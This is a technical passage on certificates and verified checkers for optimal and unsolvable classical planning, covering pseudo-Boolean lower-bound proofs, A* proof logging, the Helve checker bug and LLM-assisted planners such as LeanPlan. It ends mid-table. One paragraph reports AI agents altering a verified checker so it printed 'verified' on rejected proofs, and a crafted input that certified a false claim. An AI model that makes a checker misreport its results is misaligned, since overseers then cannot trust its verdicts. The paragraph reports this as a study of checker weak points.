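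The encoding describes the state and cost before and after a single action. As in the tests for inductive certificates, every state variable v has a primed copy v′ for its value after the action. The variables c₀, c₁, c₂, … store the cost so far as a binary number, and their primed copies store the cost after the action. For a bound B, the highest index is log₂ B, rounded up, so B = 2 needs only c₀ and c₁. B = 2,000 needs twelve cost variables, whereas the 2023 compilation adds 2,000 counter variables to the task.

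The variant of the airlock task in which the inner door starts open and the goal is out-open has an optimal plan of cost 2. For B = 2, its encoding uses these reified constraints, with descriptive names in place of the paper's symbols:

| New variable | Constraint it stands for |
|---|---|
| init | in-open + ¬in-closed + ¬out-open + out-closed ≥ 4 |
| goal | out-open ≥ 1 |
| spent(k) | c₀ + 2c₁ ≥ k |
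| spent′(k) | c₀′ + 2c₁′ ≥ k |
| up(1) | (c₀′ + 2c₁′) − (c₀ + 2c₁) = 1 |
| same(v) | v and v′ have the same value |
| step | the variables for the four actions add up to at least 1 |

The constraints for up(1) and same(v) each take several reifications because they are not single inequalities. The encoding introduces spent(k) only for the values of k that the proof uses. Otherwise a bound in the millions would require millions of variables.

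Each action has one variable and one constraint. If the variable for close-inner is 1, then

up(1) + in-open + in-closed′ + ¬in-open′ + same(out-open) + same(out-closed) + ¬spent′(2) ≥ 7.

The left-hand side has seven terms, each at most 1, so all of them must be 1. The cost therefore rises by 1, the inner door was open and is now closed, the outer door stays as it was, and the new cost is below 2. The last term limits the encoding to steps that keep the total cost below B.

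The constraints allow a model to select several actions at once only if they all produce the same new state at the same cost. This is harmless because any one of those actions alone would make the same step.

### State-cost pairs and three lemmas

A lower-bound certificate describes a set Φ of pairs (s, c), where s is a state and c is the cost spent to reach it. Φ may include pairs that no sequence of actions produces. The certificate encodes Φ as a sequence of reified constraints ending in an output variable φ, which is 1 exactly when (s, c) is in Φ. Each constraint may use the state variables, the cost variables and the reification variables defined earlier in the sequence, much as a gate in a circuit uses the outputs of earlier gates.

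The certificate also contains proofs of three lemmas:

- Initial state lemma: Φ contains the initial state at cost 0. As a constraint, (init ∧ ¬spent(1)) → φ.
- Goal lemma: Φ contains goal states only at costs of B or more. As a constraint, (goal ∧ φ) → spent(B).
- Inductivity lemma: no step within the bound leads out of Φ. As a constraint, (φ ∧ step) → φ′, where φ′ is the primed copy of φ.

These are the three properties of an inductive certificate, except that each state is paired with a cost and goal states are allowed if their cost is at least B.

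A valid certificate proves that every plan costs at least B. Suppose instead that some plan costs less than B. Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the states it passes through, and let gᵢ be the cost of the actions up to sᵢ. By the initial state lemma, Φ contains (s₀, g₀), since s₀ is the initial state and g₀ = 0. Costs never decrease along the plan, so every gᵢ is at most gₙ, which is below B. The encoding therefore contains every step of the plan, and by the inductivity lemma, Φ contains each pair (sᵢ, gᵢ) in turn, including (sₙ, gₙ). But sₙ is a goal state, so gₙ is at least B by the goal lemma, which is a contradiction.

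*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) states that the converse also holds. If no plan costs less than B, let Φ contain every pair (s, c) with c below B for which some sequence of actions leads from the initial state to s at a cost of exactly c. Then Φ contains the initial state at cost 0 and no goal state, and no step within the bound leads out of it.

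The checker receives the original task, the certificate, and the plan's cost from a plan validator such as VAL. It confirms that the constraints encode the task and makes the primed copy of the circuit itself. VeriPB then checks the three proofs. The 2023 compilation has no comparable check against the original task.

### The airlock variant with a bound of 2

In the airlock variant, Φ can consist of two groups of pairs:

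- the initial state {in-open, out-closed} at any cost of 0 or more;
- the state with both doors closed, {in-closed, out-closed}, at any cost of 1 or more.

Three reifications describe this set:

p ⇔ in-open + ¬in-closed + ¬out-open + out-closed + spent(0) ≥ 5

q ⇔ ¬in-open + in-closed + ¬out-open + out-closed + spent(1) ≥ 5

φ ⇔ p + q ≥ 1

RUP can prove the initial state lemma in one step. If init is 1, the four state variables have the values that p requires. Every cost is at least 0, so spent(0) is 1 too. Then p is 1, and so is φ.

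The goal lemma also takes one step. Assume that goal and φ are 1 and that spent(2) is 0. Then out-open is 1. Since p and q can be 1 only if out-open is 0, they are both 0. This makes φ 0, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof of the inductivity lemma considers p and q separately. If p is 1, the inner door is open and the outer door is closed. The two opening actions require in-closed, and close-outer requires out-open, so only close-inner is applicable. It leads to the state with both doors closed and raises the cost from at least 0 to at least 1, as the primed copy of q requires.

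If q is 1, the cost is already at least 1. The proof adds the constraint for the current cost to the one for an action of cost 1:

c₀ + 2c₁ ≥ 1

(c₀′ + 2c₁′) − (c₀ + 2c₁) ≥ 1

The sum is c₀′ + 2c₁′ ≥ 2, so the new cost would reach the bound. Every action's constraint forbids this, and no step is possible from these pairs. All three lemmas therefore hold, and no plan costs less than 2. Φ does not have to contain the state that open-outer would produce, because that step reaches cost 2.

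### Unsolvability from a large enough bound

Dold and colleagues list proving unsolvability as one use of these certificates. This requires a B so large that any solvable task has a plan that costs less. A suitable value follows from the number of states, because any solvable task has a plan that visits no state twice. If a plan does repeat a state, removing the actions between the two visits leaves a plan that costs no more.

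The original airlock task, in which both doors start closed and the goal is to have both open, has 16 states. A plan without repeated states therefore has at most 15 actions, each of cost 1, so a certificate for B = 16 rules out every plan.

One way to build it is to use the eight-state invariant from the inductive certificate and ignore the cost. The invariant's three conditions become ¬in-open + ¬out-open ≥ 1, ¬in-open + ¬in-closed ≥ 1 and ¬out-open + ¬out-closed ≥ 1. The planner reifies each one and defines φ as true when all three hold. The goal lemma follows because no goal state satisfies the first condition, whatever the cost.

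A low bound would not be enough. With B = 1, the encoding contains no steps, because every action would bring the cost to 1. The initial state alone would then satisfy the inductivity lemma, but the certificate would prove only that no plan costs 0.

With n state variables and a highest action cost of m, the same reasoning gives B = (2ⁿ − 1)m + 1. B is huge, but its binary representation is short. For thirty independent airlocks, n is 120 and B is 2¹²⁰, which takes 121 cost variables.

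The heuristics in Pereira and colleagues' LeanPlan system return a large number instead of infinity, and the planner discards every state whose estimate reaches that number. The number is far above the cost of any plan in their experiments, but the proofs do not establish that the discarded states are dead ends.

### Writing the proof during an A* search

Dold and colleagues extend A* so that it writes most of the proof during the search, which they call proof logging. A planner could instead build Φ after the search, but it would have to reconstruct why it discarded each state. The closed list contains the states that A* has removed from its open list, and Φ combines information from both lists.

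Whenever A* removes a state s that it reached at cost g, it logs a reification of "the state is s and the cost is at least g". For each action applicable in s, it then writes a derivation showing that the resulting pair is also in Φ. If A* drops a successor because it already knows a path to the same state at the same or lower cost, it also logs that a cost above the higher threshold is above the lower one.

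For every state that A* evaluates, the heuristic supplies its own set of pairs and a variable that represents this set. When the search ends, A* defines φ as true if the variable for at least one closed state is 1 or the heuristic's variable for at least one open state is 1.

Many of these constraints refer to the bound B, which is unknown until A* has found a plan. A heuristic that estimates a remaining cost of 4, for example, needs a variable for "the cost is at least B − 4". The planner uses placeholders for such thresholds and adds their definitions after the search ends. It replaces negative thresholds with 0 and thresholds above B with B. If the plan costs 3, the placeholder for B − 4 means "the cost is at least 0", which is always true.

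The inductivity lemma follows from the way A* works. Take a state s that A* closed at cost g, and a successor s′ that it reaches at cost g′. There are three cases:

- If s is the goal state at which the search ended, then g = B. Any further step exceeds the bound, so the encoding doesn't contain it.
- If A* has closed s′, it did so at cost g′ or less. The reification for s′ covers all higher costs, so it covers this pair.
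- If s′ is still open, then g′ + h(s′) is at least B, because A* closes every state with a lower sum before it stops. The heuristic's set for s′ contains s′ at every cost from B − h(s′) upwards, so it includes g′.

Suppose B is 8 and A* has left open a state with g = 5 and h = 4. The heuristic's set contains this state paired with any cost of 4 or more, so it contains the pair with cost 5.

In the airlock variant with h-max, A* removes the initial state at cost 0 and then the state with both doors closed at cost 1. From there, open-inner leads back to the initial state at cost 2, which is no improvement on cost 0, and open-outer leads to a goal state at cost 2. A* removes the goal state last and sets B to 2. The closed states contribute the same pairs as in the worked example, plus the pairs of the goal state with costs of 2 or more, which the goal lemma allows.

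Checking the certificate does not require trusting A*. The planner writes its derivations by following the argument for the inductivity lemma, and VeriPB checks them regardless of how they were produced. If a bug made A* stop while a state with g + h below B was still open, a derivation that relies on the heuristic's set for that state would fail.

### What the heuristic has to supply

For each state s that it evaluates, a heuristic must supply a set of pairs that

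- contains s at every cost of B − h(s) or more;
- has no step within the bound that leads out of it;
- contains goal states only at costs of B or more.

This is a lower-bound certificate that starts from s instead of the initial state, with B − h(s) already spent. Dold and colleagues show how pattern databases and h-max can provide it.

For a pattern database with pattern P, the set contains a pair (s, c) if c plus the goal distance stored for s ∩ P is at least B. For the airlock variant and the pattern {in-closed, out-open}, the table has four entries:

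| Variables in the pattern that are true | Stored distance | Costs at which the set contains the state (B = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 or more |
| in-closed | 1 | 1 or more |
| out-open | 0 | 2 or more |
| in-closed and out-open | 0 | 2 or more |

The planner writes two reifications for each entry. The first is true if the current state matches the entry, and the second is true if the state matches and the cost has reached the threshold. A final reification is true if the second is true for any entry.

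The goal lemma holds because every goal state has a stored distance of 0, so its threshold is B. The inductivity lemma holds because an action of cost j raises the cost by j and lowers the stored distance by at most j. In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, Traytel (2026) confirmed with the proof assistant Isabelle that the construction needs no other properties of the table. A bug that stores a distance higher than the true one in the smaller task violates one of these two properties, so the corresponding proof fails.

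The planner uses the same set for every state that the heuristic evaluates, so it writes the proofs of these two lemmas only once. For each evaluated state, one RUP step then shows that the set contains the state at the required cost and all higher costs. In the airlock variant, the set contains the initial state at cost 0, so the pattern database alone is enough to prove the bound of 2.

H-max needs a new set for every evaluated state, because it computes costs from that state. Let W(v) be the cost that h-max assigns to making variable v true, or h(s) if that is lower. The set contains a state t at cost c if c is at least B − h(s), and at least B − h(s) + W(v) for every variable v that is true in t. The idea is that a true variable can bring the goal closer by at most the cost of making it true.

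For the initial state of the airlock variant, h(s) is 2, and W is 0 for in-open and out-closed, 1 for in-closed and 2 for out-open. With B = 2, the set contains states with out-open at cost 2 or more, other states with in-closed at cost 1 or more, and the rest at cost 0 or more. These state-cost pairs are the same as those in the table for the pattern database.

The limit of h(s) in the definition of W suits fast implementations of h-max, which stop once they have computed the value for the goal, without computing the costs of more expensive variables. The certificate can treat all these variables alike. A state in which one of them is true belongs to the set only at costs of B or more.

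The inductivity proof for h-max is done one action at a time, using the precondition with the highest W. Any variable the action adds has a W of at most that value plus the action's cost, so the increase in cost is enough to reach the new variable's threshold. Variables the action deletes have no threshold afterwards, and for unchanged variables the cost only moves further past the threshold.

### The overhead in theory

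Dold and colleagues argue that proof logging slows A* down by at most a constant factor, provided the same is true of the heuristic. The reification for a closed state lists every state variable, as the planner already did when it generated the state. The derivations for an action accompany the generation of its successor, which the search does anyway. The final definition of φ has one term for each closed or open state, and the initial state and goal lemmas for the search each need only one RUP step beyond what was already proved for the heuristic.

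For a simple implementation of pattern databases, the heuristic's share also stays within a constant factor. Proving the inductivity lemma requires going through every action for every table entry, which such an implementation already does to fill the table. A better implementation works backwards from the goal and never visits entries from which the goal cannot be reached. To match its efficiency, Dold and colleagues give a second version of the certificate in which a single reification covers all the unvisited entries.

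The result for h-max is weaker. For each evaluated state, the proof needs effort proportional to the number of state variables for every action, except actions whose preconditions have an h-max value at least as high as the goal's. A fast implementation of h-max processes only an action's preconditions and effects, which may involve a handful of variables out of thousands. The overhead is therefore polynomial, as the definition of efficient generation requires, but it can be far more than a constant factor.

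The argument also covers only the time needed to write the proof. VeriPB checks the proof in time polynomial in its size, but a one-line RUP step can take much longer to check than to write. For each closed state, for example, one RUP step has to rule out every inapplicable action. The log also describes the search one expanded state at a time, as do the inductive certificates for A*, which could reach several gigabytes.

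The 2025 paper contains no experiments, so the actual slowdown, proof sizes and checking times are unknown. In an October 2026 review of certifying planners, Pereira and colleagues listed no optimality certificates other than those of 2023 and 2025.

A formally verified planner avoids the overhead of logging. *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans* (Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger, 2026) presents such a planner, which uses A* with h-max. The proof applies only to that planner, whereas any planner that can write the inequalities can use VeriPB.

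### How general the inequalities are

Dold and colleagues use A* with these two heuristics as a case study. They expect their method to work for any heuristic whose reasoning translates efficiently into pseudo-Boolean constraints, and they conjecture that it covers a wide range of planners. They also expect the argument for pattern databases to work for other heuristics that simplify the state space. The planner would only need different constraints to identify which states of the full task belong to each state of the simplified one.

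There are good reasons to think the conjecture is right. With BDDs or Horn formulas, the checker has to test whether one set lies inside another, so the format is limited to representations that make these tests fast. With inequalities, the planner has to prove the inclusion, and the checker only verifies the proof. A few reifications can represent a BDD node, and one can represent a clause, so a single certificate can mix sets that came from BDDs with sets that came from Horn formulas. However, the planner must find a short proof for every step.

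The lights example, with twenty lights, shows the benefit of arithmetic. Let onᵢ be true if light i is on, and let "cost" abbreviate the weighted sum of the cost variables. The inequality

cost + ¬on₁ + ¬on₂ + … + ¬on₂₀ ≥ 20

describes a suitable Φ by itself. At the start, all twenty lights are off and the cost is 0, so the left-hand side is 20. Each switch raises the cost by 1 and reduces the number of lights that are off by at most 1, so the left-hand side never falls. When every light is on, the inequality says that the cost is at least 20.

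Cost partitioning uses the same kind of sum. For the master switch that turns on two lights at a cost of 2, the inequality cost + ¬on₁ + ¬on₂ ≥ 2 adds the two heuristics' estimates to the cost so far. Using the switch raises the cost by 2 and lowers each estimate by at most 1, so the sum stays at 2 or more. The optimal cost is therefore 2.

Larger cases could follow this pattern. The stored distance from a pattern database is a weighted sum of the variables that identify its entries, so the distances from several databases and the cost so far fit into one inequality. For each action, the proof would add up how far each distance can fall, and the total would be at most the action's cost because the databases split that cost. If the shares are fractions, the planner can multiply the inequality by a common denominator. Dold and colleagues are optimistic about cost partitioning because of this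 ability to do arithmetic on individual steps.

The size of the proof would depend on how often the planner computes a new cost partitioning. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (2026) describes finding the best partitioning as a linear program whose solution can differ between states. Each new partitioning would need its own inequality and inductivity proof. Many planners save time by using a suboptimal partitioning or by reusing one for many states. Reuse would also shorten the proof, because all states with the same partitioning could share one inequality.

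## What must be trusted when a certificate is accepted

Once a sound checker has accepted a certificate, the claim is true even if the planner is faulty or malicious. The user still relies on five other things:

- the definition of a planning task that the checker uses, including what it means to apply an action;
- the checker's code;
- the parser and grounder, which turn PDDL files into the finite task that the checker reads;
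- the compiler that turned the checker into machine code;
- the hardware and operating system on which the checker runs.

Researchers have reduced the need to trust the first four by using proof assistants, programs such as Isabelle or Lean that check every step of a formal proof. These proofs don't cover the hardware, but a certificate is a file, so anyone who suspects a hardware fault can check the certificate again on another machine.

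### A bug in Helve

Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, reports a critical bug in Helve, the C++ checker for proofs about dead states. These proofs can include statements that one set of actions is a subset of another, A ⊆ A′. Helve loaded A′ in place of A, so it compared A′ with itself and accepted every such statement, true or false.

A false proof could exploit this for the solvable variant of the airlock:

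1. State that the set of all actions lies inside the empty set. This is false, but Helve accepts it.
2. State that using no actions, the initial state leads nowhere new. This is true.
3. Apply the rule that whatever holds for a set of actions also holds for every subset. By step 1, "all actions" counts as a subset of "no actions", so no action leads out of the initial state.
4. The initial state is not a goal state, so it is dead and the task is "unsolvable".

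Helve rejects this exact proof because it does not allow basic statements in which both sides consist of built-in sets such as {I} and ∅. Nicodemus notes that the derivation can be adapted to avoid this restriction for specific tasks. He expects that surprising results would have exposed the bug fairly quickly. That seems less certain if the planners are correct, since their true statements pass with or without the bug. Checkers exist to catch faulty or malicious planners, and it would take such a planner to reveal the bug.

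### A verified plan validator

The first formally verified checker in planning was for plans. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that the established validator VAL accepted some incorrect plans. Some correct plans made VAL crash and another validator, INVAL, run forever. They trace the risk of such faults to a trade-off between speed and code that clearly follows the meaning of PDDL. VAL's C++ code contains many optimisations that hide its connection to that meaning, while INVAL's Lisp code follows it more closely but is much slower.

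A proof assistant avoids the trade-off by separating the definition from the program. The definition can use mathematical notions that no computer could execute directly, which keeps it short. Abdulaziz and Lammich counted the lines needed for several notions, leaving out features beyond STRIPS where they could:

| Notion | VAL | INVAL | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying an action | 75 | 23 | 3 |
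| An action is applicable in a state | 67 | 69 | 15 |
| An action instance is well-formed | 87 | 77 | 25 |
| A plan is valid | 224 | 163 | 50 |

They then wrote an efficient validator and proved that it gives the same answers as the definition. For instance, the definition of subtypes refers to all types reachable through a relation, while the validator runs a depth-first search on a table. Isabelle generates Standard ML code from the validator. In their experiments, this code was much faster than INVAL and competitive with VAL.

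The proof would guarantee little if the definition were wrong. A user can check the definition by reading it and by looking at theorems that should hold if it is right. One shows that executing a well-typed plan never produces a malformed state. Another shows that the definition agrees with an independent account of STRIPS by Vladimir Lifschitz.

The validator supports STRIPS with types, constants, equality and action costs, and with negation and disjunction in preconditions. It excludes one way of declaring types because existing validators interpret it differently. The formal definitions describe a task as a data structure rather than as text, so the proof does not cover the program that reads the PDDL file. *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020) also provides a verified checker for the task format that the planner Fast Downward uses internally.

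### The Lean checker for unsolvability

A verified plan validator can confirm only the easy half of an optimality claim, that the plan is valid, and it cannot confirm unsolvability. Nicodemus set out to build a verified replacement for Helve in Lean. His code contains two versions of the proof system. The first is purely mathematical, and he proved it sound and complete. The second follows Helve's file format and is meant to run. A translation turns every certificate that the second version accepts into a proof in the first, so acceptance implies that the task is unsolvable.

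The project has 6,281 lines, but its guarantee depends only on the 411 that define STRIPS tasks, parse them and run the checker. Lean checks the rest, so a user doesn't have to read it. In Helve, which has 7,866 lines, a mistake in any part that decides whether a statement holds could let a false proof through.

However, the checker in the thesis was unfinished. Lean allows a placeholder called "sorry" where a proof or a piece of code is missing, and the checker still had these placeholders for BDDs, Horn formulas and explicit lists of states. It also lacked the test for inclusions between two different representations. The program therefore could not yet check real certificates, and there are no speed figures. The project's page, *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, describes the validator as implemented and formally verified, which is a stronger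 claim than the thesis makes.

The formalization led to the discovery of the bug in Helve and of a slip in the definition of dead states in Eriksson's thesis. The definition counted only the states a plan visits after its first action, leaving out the initial state, so read literally it allows the initial state to be dead even when a plan exists. The formalization also showed that a checker can test two kinds of basic statement without the operation for intersecting two sets, which Eriksson's proof had required.

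### CakePB and PBLean

Verified checkers already work for certificates made of pseudo-Boolean inequalities. In the process Anders and colleagues describe, VeriPB first rewrites a proof into a more restricted "kernel format". CakePB, the verified backend, then checks the rewritten proof against the original constraints. A mistake in the rewriting can at worst produce a proof that CakePB rejects or a different valid proof of the same claim, so VeriPB no longer needs to be trusted.

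CakePB also removes the need to trust the compiler. Szeider (2026) explains in *PBLEAN* that CakePB's developers verified it in the proof assistant HOL4 and compiled it with CakeML, which has a verified compiler. In his view, the drawback is that CakePB only prints a verdict, which a larger formal proof cannot use as a step.

Szeider's own tool, PBLean, reads proofs in the same kernel format and turns them into Lean theorems. It offers two levels of trust. In the stricter mode, it builds a complete Lean proof from the certificate, and the user only has to trust Lean's kernel, the small program that checks all Lean proofs. In the faster mode, it runs a compiled checker that Szeider proved sound in Lean, so the user must also trust Lean's compiler. He timed both on proofs that certain graphs have no set of k vertices without an edge between them:

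| Lines in the proof | Kernel only | Compiled checker |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 2.3 s | 0.8 s |
| 233 | 19.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 554 | over 60 s | 1.3 s |
| 9,808 | over 60 s | 20.6 s |
| 62,924 | over 60 s | 200.5 s |

The strict mode is therefore limited to very small proofs. Even the fast mode might be too slow for planning. The proof-logging A* of Dold and colleagues writes at least one derivation for every successor, so a search with a million successors would need more than a million lines. At about 3 milliseconds per line, the rate for the longest proof in the table, checking them would take nearly an hour.

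Neither tool checks whether the constraints describe the right problem. If an encoding of the airlock variant left out close-inner, there would be a valid proof that no plan costs less than 100. Szeider addresses this with verified encodings. Each is a Lean function that produces the constraints, with a proof that if the constraints have no solution, neither does the original problem. He provides such encodings for eight combinatorial problems, including graph problems and bin packing, but not for planning.

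For the lower-bound certificates of Dold and colleagues, someone would have to write and verify the program that encodes the task and assembles the three lemmas. Nicodemus reported in January 2026 that no implementation of these certificates existed. He considered CakeML a better basis for a verified implementation than Lean, because CakePB already exists in CakeML.

### Traytel's formalization

In June 2026, Traytel proved in Isabelle the main theorem that such a verified encoding would need: if a certificate is valid for a bound B, every plan costs at least B. His formalization covers the certificates of Dold and colleagues, including the encoding of the task, the cutting planes rules and the three lemmas. He also proved that a completed A* search yields a valid certificate if its lists of states meet the conditions in the paper and the heuristic supplies valid certificates of its own.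 Further theorems show that pattern databases and h-max can supply such certificates.

Language models wrote most of the formalization. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash produced the part up to the soundness theorem under Traytel's direction, and Claude Fable 5 produced the rest with little interaction. Isabelle checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so a reader does not have to trust the models' reasoning but must still confirm that the definitions and theorems express what was intended. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. To rule that out, the formalization applies each set of assumptions to a small example task and derives the optimality of a plan for that task from start to finish.

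Traytel points out two departures from the paper. The larger one is that a single reverse unit propagation step in the formalization may derive any constraint that follows logically, even one for which VeriPB needs explicit additions and a division.

This does not weaken the soundness theorem, which now covers every proof VeriPB would accept and many more. But the theorems about A* and the heuristics are weaker, because they show that the three lemmas are true and not that VeriPB would accept the particular steps described in the paper for the planner to write. For the same reason, the formalization does not cover the length of proofs.

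The other difference is technical and concerns the variables for cost thresholds. In the paper, the heuristic's part of a certificate uses the variables that the search has already defined, while in the formalization it defines them again from the binary digits of the cost. The formalization covers any finite bound, but not the further argument that a large enough bound proves a task unsolvable. It consists of theorems about certificates and does not replace VeriPB or CakePB, the programs that check them.

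### Parsing and grounding

VAL, INVAL and the verified plan validator all read the PDDL files directly. If a planner's grounder produces an action that the domain does not allow, the validator rejects any plan that uses it. Certificates of unsolvability lack this protection because, as Nicodemus notes, in all existing implementations Fast Downward parses and grounds the task and writes the STRIPS version that the checker reads.

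The dangerous mistake in grounding is to lose an action. Suppose the grounder drops close-inner from the solvable airlock variant. No action is then applicable in the initial state, so the reduced task is unsolvable, and even a perfect checker will accept the certificate. Nicodemus considers an unverified grounder reasonable for a first implementation but not acceptable for a fully formalized checker. He suggests either a verified grounder or a proof system that works on PDDL directly. The verified plan validator in Isabelle includes a grounder, but he expects it would be hard to integrate into Lean.

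A third option is a grounder that writes its own certificate. In *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) built one for problems stated in first-order logic over a finite set of objects. The grounder logs each step in which it replaces a variable with objects or simplifies a formula. A separate checker uses the log to confirm that the grounded problem is equivalent to the original. They report that checking adds a small constant factor to the grounding time.

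Their system does not accept PDDL, but the task is similar. In their input format, each variable can have a condition on known facts, and the grounder skips objects that violate it. The requirement that the two doors in open(d, e) be different is one such condition. A certificate for grounding the airlock would have to produce two instances of the schema and justify leaving out the other two. Planners also delete actions whose preconditions can never become true. Justifying those deletions would need a stronger argument because they depend on reachability, perhaps an argument like those in the certificates of unsolvability.

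In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write verified checkers for SAT solvers, SMT solvers (which add theories such as arithmetic), and solvers for answer-set programming, a rule-based language for search problems. The project did not cover planning. For most certificate formats, the agents wrote one checker in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust. Both answer-set checkers accepted 15,662 proofs from the solver clingo. The work also uncovered errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. The SAT checker could be useful in planning, since Eriksson and Helmert's proofs for property directed reachability can include certificates from a SAT solver. But Philipp still lists the grounder for answer-set programs as a trusted component.

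Two of his findings show how errors can survive where a verified program reads its input or prints its result. In one test, the agents altered a verified checker so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The altered program still passed verification, because the theorem did not yet cover the printed message. In another case, two programs in the chain read a specially crafted name differently, and the system certified a false claim. The agents' own tests had passed, but an independent review found the error. A checker for planning certificates has the same weak points, because it also has to read names from a file and print a verdict.

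Philipp's Rust checker for SAT proofs was about eight times faster than cake_lpr, an older verified checker, on 29 proofs of up to 150 MB. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because it relies on the ordinary Rust compiler, while the proof of cake_lpr extends to its machine code through CakeML.

### Verifying the planner itself

Researchers can prove once that a planner's answers are always right, instead of checking each answer. Mohammad Abdulaziz and Friedrich Kurz did this for part of a planner in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020), which verifies the translation of planning tasks into formulas for a SAT solver. They also used their translation to test an existing SAT-based planner and found that it sometimes wrongly reports that no plan of a given length exists.

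Nicodemus lists the usual objections to verifying a whole solver. Verification takes a long time, the best algorithms are hard to formalize, the verified program is slower, and every change to the program requires a change to the proof. LeanPlan, which Pereira and colleagues presented in October 2026, is the strongest evidence so far that these problems have become less severe. It has general proofs about search and grounding, and a language model adds a heuristic and an admissibility proof for each domain.

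The admissibility proof has to establish two properties for all reachable states. The heuristic must be 0 in every goal state, and no action may lower it by more than the action's cost. Along any plan, the estimate then falls to 0 in steps that together cost at least as much as the initial estimate, so the estimate was never too high. In Miconic, a domain about a lift, the model's heuristic is

2 × (passengers waiting) + (passengers in the lift) + (other floors the lift must visit).

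Each waiting passenger still has to board and leave, and each passenger in the lift still has to leave. If the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, the estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, which is the exact cost. Boarding, leaving or moving to another floor costs 1 and lowers the estimate by at most 1.

The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, works as a coding agent. It receives a Lean translation of the domain and a set of training tasks, then revises the heuristic and the proof until it finds no further improvements. It also writes checks for any assumptions its proof needs, such as that no two blocks stand directly on the same block. LeanPlan runs these checks on each new task and does not use the heuristic if one fails. The checks also exposed an error in a competition task.

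A separate program decides whether to accept the result. It rejects new axioms, placeholders for missing proofs, and the command that PBLean's fast mode uses to let a proof rely on compiled code. It then rebuilds everything and runs the planner on the training tasks. With the heuristic, the planner must solve at least as many of them as Scorpion, the leading optimal planner, and expand fewer states in total on the tasks both solve.

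The agent succeeded in all 13 domains that Pereira and colleagues tried, ten from the 2023 planning competition and three new ones that could not have been in its training data. It took 70 minutes and cost $17.30 per domain on average. Each planner then had 300 seconds and 8 GiB of memory per test task:

| Test tasks | Scorpion, blind search | LeanPlan, blind search | Scorpion, recommended settings | LeanPlan, generated heuristics |
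|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 in ten competition domains | 157 | 154 | 221 | 281 |
| 270 in three new domains | 9 | 8 | 51 | 67 |

LeanPlan's verified code loses little speed in blind search. On competition tasks that both planners solved, its blind search took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's, and it solved only three fewer tasks. With heuristics, LeanPlan solved more competition tasks than Scorpion, but most of its lead came from the domain Spanner, where it solved 72 tasks and Scorpion 30. In the other competition domains, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks and Scorpion 191. Scorpion solved more tasks in four of the ten domains. The comparison also favours LeanPlan because its heuristics are tailored to each domain, while Scorpion's work for any domain.

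LeanPlan accepts only STRIPS tasks in which every action costs 1. Three of the 1,170 test tasks failed the assumption checks, including one that Scorpion solved. Pereira and colleagues ran the agent only once per domain and tried no other model. Users also have to trust Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the PDDL parser, and the Lean definitions of what PDDL means.

LeanPlan does not certify that a task is unsolvable, which is the most important limitation for forbidden conditions. Its heuristics return 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, in place of infinity, so the proof shows only that no plan from a discarded state costs less than that. When the search runs out of states, LeanPlan therefore reports that it found no plan, not that none exists. Pereira and colleagues attribute the large gain in Spanner to a test for dead ends, so the planner's most successful heuristic relies on reasoning that the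 proofs only partly cover.

The gap looks small for tasks with at most 40 variables, because they have at most 2⁴⁰ states and so any solvable one has a plan that costs less than 2⁴⁰. But most planning tasks have many more variables. The theorems about LeanPlan's search also cover only the plans it returns, so they don't apply when it returns none.

### One proof per answer or one for all

The main advantage of a proof that covers all answers is that it adds no computation at run time. Experiments by Mugdan and colleagues showed that certificates add a lot. For a company that runs its own planner thousands of times in the same domain, an approach like LeanPlan's is a strong choice.

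Certificates have an advantage over verified planners when the person who needs the answer did not run the planner. The supplier of antenna towers can say that its claim came from a verified planner, but the customer cannot tell which program ran, or on which input, and would have to repeat the whole search to be sure. With a certificate, the customer only has to run a checker, and can choose one written by someone other than the supplier.

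Certificates also place fewer demands on the planner. Developers can change its code, use unverified libraries or let a language model write the search without changing the checker. With a verified planner, they must repair the proof after such changes. A verified planner also depends on a compiler and runtime to execute a long search correctly, and a memory fault during that search could corrupt the answer unnoticed. If the same fault occurs in a planner that writes certificates, the checker will normally reject the certificate.

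A verified checker combines the two approaches, because it is itself a program with a proof that covers all its answers. Checkers are usually simpler than planners and change less often, so they are easier to verify and their proofs stay valid for longer. For claims that no plan exists, this combination seems the better choice, but it is not yet complete for existing classical planners. Helve works but is unverified, its Lean replacement was unfinished in January 2026, and both start from a task grounded by an unverified program. Wang and Abdulaziz connected a verified translation to a verified checker for temporal planning, which includes STRIPS tasks as a special case. However, their method passes the task to a model checker, so it cannot certify an existing planner's answer.

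## Stating a forbidden condition as an unsolvable task

A certificate can prove that no plan under a domain model reaches a forbidden state. To get such a proof, the modeller makes the forbidden condition the goal of a planning task, as in the original airlock task.

Stating a forbidden condition as a planning goal is an older idea than planning certificates. Massacci (1997), in *Breaking security protocols as an AI planning problem*, proposed treating an attack on a communication protocol as a plan whose goal is a security violation. Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg (2013), in *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*, note that proving a forbidden state unreachable corresponds to proving that there is no plan. The newsletter *Computer Things* describes planning and model checking as mathematically the same. A model checker finds a plan for a goal when asked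 to verify that the goal never holds, and a planner can check a property when given the property's negation as its goal.

### Three claims about safety

"No plan reaches a forbidden state" can mean different things, depending on which sequences of actions count. It helps to separate three claims:

| Claim | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | One particular plan never makes the forbidden condition true. | Execute the plan in the model and test every state. |
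| Safe goal | No plan for the intended goal ever makes it true. | Add an action that records the condition, require both the record and the intended goal, and certify that the task is unsolvable. |
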